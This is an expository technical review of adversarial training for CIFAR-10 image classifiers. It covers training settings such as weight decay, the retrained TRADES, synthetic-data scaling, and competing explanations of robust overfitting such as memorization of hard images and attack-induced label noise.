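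An activation function is the non-linear operation between a network's layers. Softplus, a smooth version of the usual ReLU, gained 0.72 points under PGD-10 on ResNet-18 but none on WRN-34-10, and Pang and colleagues suggest that smoothness helps small networks more. Tanh and SELU did about four points worse than ReLU, but the comparison isn't clean because the Tanh and SELU networks used a weight decay of only 0.00005. They did much worse still at 0.0005.

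### The recipe and the retrained TRADES

For CIFAR-10, Pang and colleagues recommend:

- a batch size of 128 and gradient descent with momentum
- a weight decay of 0.0005
- batch normalization in eval mode while crafting training attacks
- a network with residual connections, which let signals skip layers
- optionally, label smoothing of 0.1 to 0.2 and a smooth activation function

"Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training" describes warm-up as unnecessary. Combining the other tricks does not add their gains together. On WRN-34-10, a model with eval mode, Softplus and label smoothing of 0.1 reached 52.21% under AutoAttack, compared with 52.19% for the default. On WRN-34-20, the same combination reached 53.23%, compared with 53.26% for the default, though clean accuracy rose by 0.9 points. The settings of Rice and colleagues therefore already provided nearly all of the recipe's robustness, and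 the recipe is mainly useful for helping researchers avoid bad settings.

Pang and colleagues then retrained TRADES to see whether the lesson carried over. According to their text, raising its weight decay from 0.0002 to 0.0005 improved clean accuracy by about 1% and AutoAttack accuracy by about 4%. Their detailed results are more modest for most configurations:

| Network and batch-normalization mode | Budget | Clean | AutoAttack | Gain under AutoAttack |
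|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10, train | 0.031 | 83.86% → 84.17% | 51.52% → 53.51% | 1.99 |
| WRN-34-10, eval | 0.031 | 85.17% → 85.34% | 51.85% → 54.64% | 2.79 |
| WRN-34-10, train | 8/255 | 84.50% → 84.04% | 50.94% → 53.83% | 2.89 |
| WRN-34-10, eval | 8/255 | 85.17% → 85.48% | 51.54% → 53.80% | 2.26 |
| WRN-34-20, train | 8/255 | 84.50% → 85.87% | 51.18% → 54.22% | 3.04 |
| WRN-34-20, eval | 8/255 | 85.48% → 86.43% | 50.59% → 54.39% | 3.80 |

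(With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a budget of 8 becomes 8/255, or about 0.0314, which the original TRADES code rounds to 0.031.) Only the last row comes close to 4 points. That model scored 54.39% and took first place among methods without extra data on the AutoAttack benchmark, where the previous best was 53.74%. The method dates from 2019 and regained the lead with little more than a change in one number.

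Two forms of adversarial training that use less compute gained less from the same change. FastAT, which uses one-step attacks, improved by 1.07 points under AutoAttack, and FreeAT, which reuses gradient computations, improved by 1.42. Both trained for far fewer epochs (15 for FastAT and 24 for FreeAT), so weight decay had less time to take effect.

### Repeated runs and other data sets

Pang and colleagues report repeated runs only for the retrained TRADES on WRN-34-10. Over five random seeds, AutoAttack accuracy averaged 53.94% (standard deviation 0.10) for a budget of 8/255 and 54.28% (standard deviation 0.24) for a budget of 0.031. Gowal and colleagues trained their PGD-AT baseline ten times and found a spread of 0.23. If the other experiments vary about as much, chance cannot explain the effects of weight decay, unscaled batch size or a weakened attack. The gains from label smoothing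 and Softplus are less certain, and those from warm-up cannot be distinguished from zero. Choosing checkpoints by PGD-10 accuracy may also slightly inflate the PGD-10 figures.

All the experiments use CIFAR-10, and Pang and colleagues warn that their conclusions may not hold for other data sets or forms of adversarial training. The best value of weight decay does vary between data sets. In *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Ardekani (2022) searched for the best fixed value on six of them. They settled on 0.00089 for CIFAR-10 and 0.0005 for CIFAR-100. Their value for a collection of flower photographs (0.005) was ten thousand times their value for SVHN, a set of house-number images (0.0000005).

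Their remedy, presented at NeurIPS 2023, recalculates the weight decay at every step:

$$\lambda_t=\lambda_{\mathrm{awd}}\cdot\frac{\|\nabla w_t\|}{\|w_t\|}$$

The numerator is the size of the loss gradient over the whole network, and the denominator is the size of the weights. The rule keeps the pull of weight decay in a fixed proportion to the pull of the loss, so the researcher chooses only that proportion, λ_awd. The best values of λ_awd on the six data sets ranged from 0.014 to 0.067, so the largest was less than five times the smallest. On CIFAR-10, the best fixed weight decay gave 45.19% AutoAttack accuracy and 84.31% clean accuracy, while the adaptive rule gave 50.03% and 87.08%. The adaptive rule also improved robustness on the other five data sets, by 0.5 to 6.9 points.

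The CIFAR-10 gain is less impressive beside other groups' results. Gowal and colleagues reached 50.80% on the same architecture with ordinary weight decay of 0.0005, so the adaptive rule only matched a well-trained baseline. Ghiasi and colleagues probably measured their gain against a baseline weakened by their learning-rate schedule. They lowered the rate along a cosine curve, and when Gowal and colleagues tried a cosine schedule instead of sudden cuts, their robust accuracy fell from 50.80% to 47.49%. With a different optimizer and a somewhat deeper network, the adaptive rule reached 54.04%, about level with the retrained TRADES.

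### From tuned settings to synthetic data

Other researchers, among them Phan and colleagues in their test of ADT, adopted the recipe as a baseline. In *Bag of Tricks for FGSM Adversarial Training*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2022) used its main settings to train a PGD-10 baseline on a close relative of ResNet-18. It reached 48.2% under AutoAttack, against the original 48.51%, so at least the default result could be reproduced. They also found that how far the first layer moves across the image at each step mattered far more than weight decay. Training with one-step FGSM attacks can collapse, with robust accuracy dropping suddenly to zero. When they made the first layer move two pixels at a time instead of one, the collapse disappeared and the network reached 44.4%.

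Gowal and colleagues surpassed Pang and colleagues' TRADES result in the same month, October 2020. They reported 56.86% robust accuracy on WRN-34-20, compared with 54.39% for the retrained TRADES on the same network. They had trained more than 150 models and combined TRADES with a smooth activation function and weight averaging, in which the model is tested with a running average of its weights from many training steps instead of its latest weights. On their PGD-AT baseline, averaging alone raised robust accuracy from 50.80% to as much as 52.31%. A much larger network, WRN-70-16, reached 57.20%, and 65.88% with 500,000 additional images from the web.

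Later progress came mostly from more images and larger networks. By April 2026 the retrained TRADES model ranked 61st on RobustBench. The best CIFAR-10 entry without additional images had a robust accuracy of 58.09%, less than four points above the TRADES model. The leading model had 73.71%, with a clean accuracy of 93.68%. Bartoldson and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained this 94-layer network on 300 million synthetic images from a diffusion model, a generator that learns to turn random noise into pictures. Synthetic images also help networks of ordinary size. A WRN-28-10 trained with 20 million of them reached 67.31%.

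MeanSparse, a modified version of the leading model, scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, but a stronger attack cut that to 73.10%. The record has otherwise not changed. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 robust CIFAR-10 models on the leaderboard for this budget, none published after 2024. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks the model of Bartoldson and colleagues first, and the survey *Lipschitz Thinking* (October 2026) still gives about 74% as the state of the art. Researchers continue to look for ways to improve results other than adding data. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026), a classifier also learns from the diffusion model's internal representations, which improved clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

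Scaling up much further looks infeasible. Training the record model took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Bartoldson and colleagues' fitted trend levels off near 90% robust accuracy, and according to *Lipschitz Thinking*, reaching that level would take around 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times as many. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) attributes the ceiling partly to attacked images that also fool people. A budget of 8 changes what a person sees in those images enough that the original label is no longer clearly correct.

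## Memorization as an explanation of robust overfitting

Robust overfitting is the fall in robust test accuracy as adversarial training continues. Higher weight decay delays it but doesn't explain it. In the memorization paper, Dong and colleagues suspected that late in training the network memorizes individual images without learning anything that generalizes to new ones. They first tested how much a network can memorize during adversarial training.

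### Training on random labels

Dong and his colleagues gave every CIFAR-10 training image a label drawn at random from the ten classes. These labels follow no pattern, so a network can fit them only by memorizing each image. Earlier researchers had shown that networks can do this with ordinary training. Adversarial training makes the task harder, because the network has to give the same meaningless label to every altered version of the image within the attack budget.

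TRADES fit random labels almost perfectly. With a perturbation budget of 8/255 and no regularization, a WRN-28-10 reached 99.80% clean and 99.55% robust accuracy on the training images. On test images, its clean accuracy was 9.79%, about the same as guessing, and its robust accuracy was 0.15%. PGD-AT did not converge on random labels, although both methods fit the true labels almost perfectly. The two methods also differed in this way on CIFAR-100 and SVHN and with two other architectures.

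TRADES succeeded with the same network, so PGD-AT did not fail because the network lacked capacity. Dong and colleagues tried PGD-AT with larger networks, a one-step attack, other optimizers and other learning rates, but none of these helped. Only reducing the perturbation budget helped, and PGD-AT converged with a budget of 1 but not with 2 or above.

Dong and his coauthors conclude that common regularizers do not significantly affect a network's ability to memorize, but their results for TRADES are less clear-cut. When they used TRADES to train on random labels, combining weight decay with random cropping and flipping left clean training accuracy at 99.25% but cut robust training accuracy to 69.62%.

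### Unstable gradients

In TRADES, the loss on clean images dominates at first. For about 25 epochs, clean training accuracy on the random labels rose while robust accuracy did not, so the network memorized the clean images first and the attacked ones later. PGD-AT has to fit attacked images from the start, and Dong and colleagues argue that this makes its gradients too unstable.

Their Theorem 1 compares the gradients at two settings of the weights, θ₁ and θ₂. Let g be the gradient of the clean loss with respect to the weights, and G the gradient of the worst-case loss. If changing the image changes g by at most K times the size of the change, then

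$$\|G(\theta_1)-G(\theta_2)\|\ \le\ \|g(\theta_1)-g(\theta_2)\|+2\epsilon K$$

The attack moves the image by at most ε, so G differs from g by at most εK at both θ₁ and θ₂. These two differences can point in opposite directions, which gives the 2εK term. When θ₁ and θ₂ are very close, the clean gradients nearly coincide, but the 2εK term remains. A tiny weight update could make the attack switch to a different perturbation, and the gradient could then jump.

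This is an upper bound, so it allows jumps but doesn't show that they happen. Dong and colleagues also derive a similar bound for TRADES, but it contains a different constant, so they cannot compare the two. Because the theorem doesn't explain why only one method converges, the argument rests on measurements. When they shifted an untrained network's weights slightly in a random direction, the PGD-AT gradient changed abruptly, while the gradients of TRADES and the clean loss changed more smoothly.

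They then repaired PGD-AT by adding clean loss:

$$(1-\gamma)\cdot\text{clean loss}+\gamma\cdot\text{worst-case loss}$$

They raised γ gradually from 0 to 1, so training ended with the ordinary PGD-AT objective. With this change, training converged on random labels. This is good evidence that PGD-AT's difficulty arises early in training, though an easier start might help for reasons other than steadier gradients.

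### Complexity measures

Networks trained on random labels are also useful for testing theories of generalization. A complexity measure is supposed to predict the gap between training and test accuracy, with lower complexity implying a smaller gap. Without regularization, the robust gap for TRADES was 99.40 points on random labels and 62.18 on true ones, so a good measure should be higher for the random-label network.

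Dong and colleagues tested whether four measures could explain robust generalization: two based on the size of the weights (the spectral norm and the ℓ1 norm), the curvature of the loss around the images, and the flatness of the loss around the weights. The first three did not correlate with the robust generalization gap, and networks trained on random labels could even appear simpler by these measures. In the paper, they describe flatness around the weights as more reliable, but in their slides they conclude that none of the four adequately explains robust generalization.

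### One-hot labels and hard examples

Training on a one-hot label pushes the network to give the labelled class a probability of 1, and adversarial training extends this to every perturbed version of the image within the budget. Dong and colleagues argue that for images close to the decision boundary, the right prediction on the worst-case versions is less confident. In this sense the one-hot label is noisy, even if it is correct for the original image. On their account, the network learns the easier images first and later memorizes the hard ones with their overconfident labels, which damages its robustness on new images.

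They had seen a similar sequence in experiments with partly random labels, where test accuracy peaked before the network fitted the wrong labels. They offer two further pieces of evidence:

- Robust overfitting does not occur when the budget is small, for example 1. A smaller budget leaves the attacked image closer to the original, so the one-hot label should suit it better.
- Different networks find the same images hard. Dong and colleagues ranked all the training images by their loss under attack for two networks trained from different random seeds. Kendall's coefficient, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.85. For a WRN-28-10 and a ResNet-18 it was 0.78.

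A coefficient of 0.85 means that the two networks rank about 92% of image pairs in the same order, so an image's hardness does not depend only on the particular training run. But neither finding shows that memorizing the hard images causes robust overfitting. A small perturbation budget makes the whole task easier as well as making the labels more suitable, and networks could agree on which images are hard even if those images did not contribute to overfitting.

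### Temporal ensembling

If overconfident labels cause the problem, discouraging overconfidence should reduce it. Dong and colleagues borrowed temporal ensembling, a technique from learning with few or noisy labels. For each training image the program stores a running average of the network's predictions on the clean image. After every epoch, the old average counts for 90% and the new prediction for 10%. The training loss for the attacked image x′ becomes

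$$L\big(f_\theta(x'),y\big)+w\,\|f_\theta(x')-\hat p\|_2^2$$

where p̂ is the stored average, scaled to sum to 1, and the weight w rises to 30 during training.

Suppose a hard image in a three-class problem has a stored prediction of (0.5, 0.4, 0.1). If the network confidently predicts (0.9, 0.08, 0.02) under attack, the cross-entropy is only 0.11, but the squared differences add up to 0.2688, so the penalty is about 8.1. Repeating the stored prediction would give a cross-entropy of 0.69 and no penalty, so the total loss is lower if the network stays unsure. For an easy image, the stored prediction is already confident, so the penalty hardly interferes with fitting the label.

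When a ResNet-18 was trained on CIFAR-10 with PGD-AT, its robust accuracy under PGD-10 dropped 7.72 points from the best to the final checkpoint. Temporal ensembling reduced the drop to 0.96 points. With TRADES, it reduced the drop from 2.77 to 0.89 points, averaged over three runs. A larger share of the drop remained on the larger WRN-34-10, where temporal ensembling reduced it from 6.31 to 2.67 points with PGD-AT.

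Dong and colleagues compared it with other remedies, all added to PGD-AT:

| Method | Final clean | Fall under PGD-10 | Best AutoAttack | Final AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 84.82% | 7.72 | 47.74% | 41.84% |
| Label smoothing | 85.16% | 4.80 | 49.02% | 44.39% |
| Co-teaching | 82.22% | 0.75 | 49.60% | 48.49% |
| Self-adaptive training | 81.86% | 0.50 | 50.21% | 49.73% |
| Distillation with weight averaging | 85.26% | 1.09 | 50.42% | 49.83% |
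| Temporal ensembling | 82.79% | 0.96 | 50.59% | 49.62% |

In co-teaching, two networks filter out suspect training images for each other. Self-adaptive training mixes the network's own predictions into the labels, and distillation trains a network on another network's predictions.

Dong and colleagues describe temporal ensembling as more robust than the other methods. That holds under PGD-10. Under AutoAttack, it holds at the best checkpoint, but two other methods score slightly higher at the final one. They also chose the best checkpoints by accuracy on the test images, which may inflate those figures. In three repeated runs, temporal ensembling averaged 50.37% at the best checkpoint and 49.36% at the final one, with standard deviations of 0.22 and 0.24. The three leading methods are therefore practically tied in robustness, and distillation with weight averaging keeps about 2.5 points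 more clean accuracy.

Label smoothing softens every label equally and removes less than half of the drop. The three leading methods adjust the targets for each image, which fits the idea that some images need softer labels than others.

### The case for small-loss examples

Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, explicitly dispute this explanation. They take the memorization paper's claim to be that examples with a large loss cause robust overfitting. But robust overfitting still occurred when they removed those examples at about epoch 100, just before overfitting begins, and it disappeared when they removed small-loss examples from the start of training.

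Yu and colleagues then divided the small-loss examples by whether their loss was already small before the learning-rate cut at epoch 100 or became small only afterwards. Robust overfitting came mainly from the second group. They suggest that the network has become so robust that the attack on these images is too weak to be useful for training.

These may be the same images that Yinpeng Dong and colleagues call hard. A hard image has a large loss until the network memorizes it and a small one afterwards, and the memorization paper places this change at about the same time. Neither group compared the two sets of images, so this is an inference. The result of removing large-loss examples at epoch 100 counts against it, because that should have removed many of the hard images before the network could memorize them. Perhaps the harmful examples had moderate losses at that point. The two removals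 also began at different times, which makes them difficult to compare.

Yu and colleagues propose raising the loss of any attacked image whose loss is below a threshold. For CIFAR-10 the threshold is 1.5, equivalent to a 22% probability for the labelled class. One version, which rescales the loss, almost eliminated the fall in accuracy under 20-step PGD (from 56.90% to 56.87%), but its accuracy under AutoAttack was only 28.12%, compared with 47.99% for PGD-AT. Yu and colleagues had expected this weakness and used this version only to check the cause of overfitting.

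Their other version perturbs the network's weights to raise the loss on these images. It held up much better under AutoAttack, with 50.70% accuracy at the best checkpoint and 50.32% at the end of training. But its success doesn't settle the dispute, because, like temporal ensembling, it hinders the network from fitting training images too closely, regardless of which images cause the overfitting.

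### Label noise created by the attack

Chengyu Dong, Liu and Shang (2021) developed a similar idea mathematically in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*. (Chengyu Dong, at the University of California, San Diego, was not part of Yinpeng Dong's group.) An attack changes an image, and therefore the probability that it belongs to each class, but adversarial training keeps the original label. If an attacked image of a frog should have only a 0.9 probability of being a frog, then labelling many such images "frog" introduces about 10% label noise.

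Their main theorem gives a lower bound on the share of wrong labels, pₑ, in the attacked training set:

$$p_e\ \ge\ \frac{\epsilon}{2}(1-q)\frac{\sigma_m}{L}-\frac{\epsilon^2}{4}\sigma_M-\sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\log\frac{2}{\delta}}$$

Here q is the quality of the data, meaning the average true probability of the assigned label. L limits how fast the true probabilities can change with the image, σₘ and σ_M bound their curvature, N is the number of images, and the bound holds with probability 1 − δ. The first term grows with the budget and shrinks as the data become less ambiguous. Chengyu Dong and colleagues use this to explain why Yinpeng Dong's group saw no robust overfitting at small budgets. The theorem fits that finding but doesn't prove it, because the actual amount of noise could be high even when the lower bound is low. The theorem also assumes the attacker uses a classifier that outputs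 the true probabilities. A second theorem covers trained classifiers, with additional error terms.

In more direct experiments, they attacked 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once, kept the results fixed and trained a network on them in the ordinary way. The network overfitted when the perturbation budget was large, for example 16. Networks trained on images with random Gaussian noise did not overfit, even with a noise radius of 80. So overfitting doesn't require an attack that changes during training, and just altering the images isn't enough to cause it.

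With a budget of 8, robust overfitting also depended on data quality, and training only on the images that several models classified most confidently reduced it. This is hard to reconcile with the experiment in which Yu and colleagues removed the large-loss examples. The results may differ because these images were chosen before training, while Yu and colleagues removed examples halfway through.

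Chengyu Dong and colleagues replaced the one-hot labels with a mixture of those labels and the predictions of an already trained robust network, using held-out images to choose the proportions. This reduced the fall in robust accuracy from 5.93 points to 0.25, and the final robust accuracy was 48.80%.

### Memorization with correct labels

Memorization can also harm robustness when every label is correct. *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Li and Li, 2023; published at ICML 2025) considers two classes that are more than twice the perturbation budget apart, so an attack can never make a label wrong. Li and Li assume that a moderately sized network can classify clean images well but not attacked ones.

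They then construct a network that returns the stored label for any input within the perturbation budget of a training image and uses the clean classifier everywhere else. This network is robust on the training set and accurate on clean test images, but attacks on new images still fool it. For N images with D pixel values each, the memorizing part needs roughly N × D additional parameters. In the worst case, a network that is also robust on new images needs a number of parameters that grows exponentially with D, so memorizing can take far fewer parameters than becoming robust.

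This construction shows that such a network exists but doesn't show that training finds it. Li and Li prove separately that adversarial training leads to memorization for a two-layer network on simplified data. By "robust overfitting" they mean the gap between robust training accuracy and robust test accuracy, so their results don't explain why test accuracy peaks and then falls.

### Images that a network cannot learn robustly

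Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, give the most direct evidence that memorizing certain images causes robust overfitting. They trained 60 ResNet-18 networks, using six methods with ten random seeds each, and tested each network at its most robust checkpoint. All 60 misclassified the same 5,217 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images under attack. Lee and Chung call these images robustly unlearnable.

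They then shuffled the labels of these images and trained a new network with PGD-AT. The network still fitted the images almost perfectly by the end of training, and its robust test accuracy rose and fell just as it had with the correct labels. When they shuffled the labels of equally many images that all 60 networks had classified correctly, robust test accuracy dropped severely. The correct labels of the unlearnable images had therefore done almost nothing to help the network classify new images. These images also went from misclassified when robust test accuracy peaked to fitted at the end of training, as the proposed reconciliation with Yu and colleagues requires.

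Yinpeng Dong and colleagues had described hard examples as intrinsic to a data set. The counts found by Lee and Chung qualify this:

| Network | Budget | Unlearnable images |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V2 | 8 | 8,979 |
| ResNet-18 | 8 | 5,217 |
| WRN-28-10 | 8 | 1,697 |
| WRN-34-10 | 8 | 1,559 |
| ResNet-18 | 4 | 642 |
| ResNet-18 | 2 | 38 |

Networks may agree on which images are harder but differ in how many they can learn. The sharp drop in unlearnable images at small perturbation budgets fits the absence of robust overfitting there. The results for networks of different sizes fit less well. In experiments by Yu and colleagues, robust accuracy under 20-step PGD fell by 7.86 points for a close relative of ResNet-18 and by 8.20 for WRN-34-10, although the larger network should have had less than a third as many unlearnable images. The number of unlearnable images therefore cannot by itself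 determine how far robustness falls.

Lee and Chung also tested whether softer labels help by distilling from two robust teachers, one with high confidence on the unlearnable images and one with low confidence. Across five distillation methods, robust accuracy fell from its peak by an average of 7.23 points with the high-confidence teacher and 0.53 with the low-confidence one. The high-confidence teacher was the more robust network (66.10% under AutoAttack, against 57.71%). This supports the idea that excessive confidence on hard images causes the drop, though the two teachers differed in other ways too.

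### Extra data as a remedy

More training images can also prevent robust overfitting. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), Wang, Tianyu Pang and colleagues report that adding images generated by a diffusion model eliminates it. Pang also coauthored the memorization paper. Rice and colleagues had earlier added 500,000 images and still needed to choose the right checkpoint. Wang and colleagues also averaged the network's weights, which may have helped prevent overfitting.

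*Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) reports a related result for certified training, which produces networks whose robustness can be proved mathematically. Training on generated images mostly closed the gap between training and test accuracy, and one million images closed it as much as ten million did.

Wang and colleagues trained on generated images with ordinary one-hot labels, not softened ones. In a run with 20 million generated images, a fifth of the training images in each epoch came from the original 50,000. Over 2,400 epochs, the network was trained on each original about 480 times, compared with 200 in the memorization paper, and still reached 67.31% accuracy under AutoAttack. Hard images with one-hot labels can therefore be repeated hundreds of times without ruining robustness when most of the training data is new.
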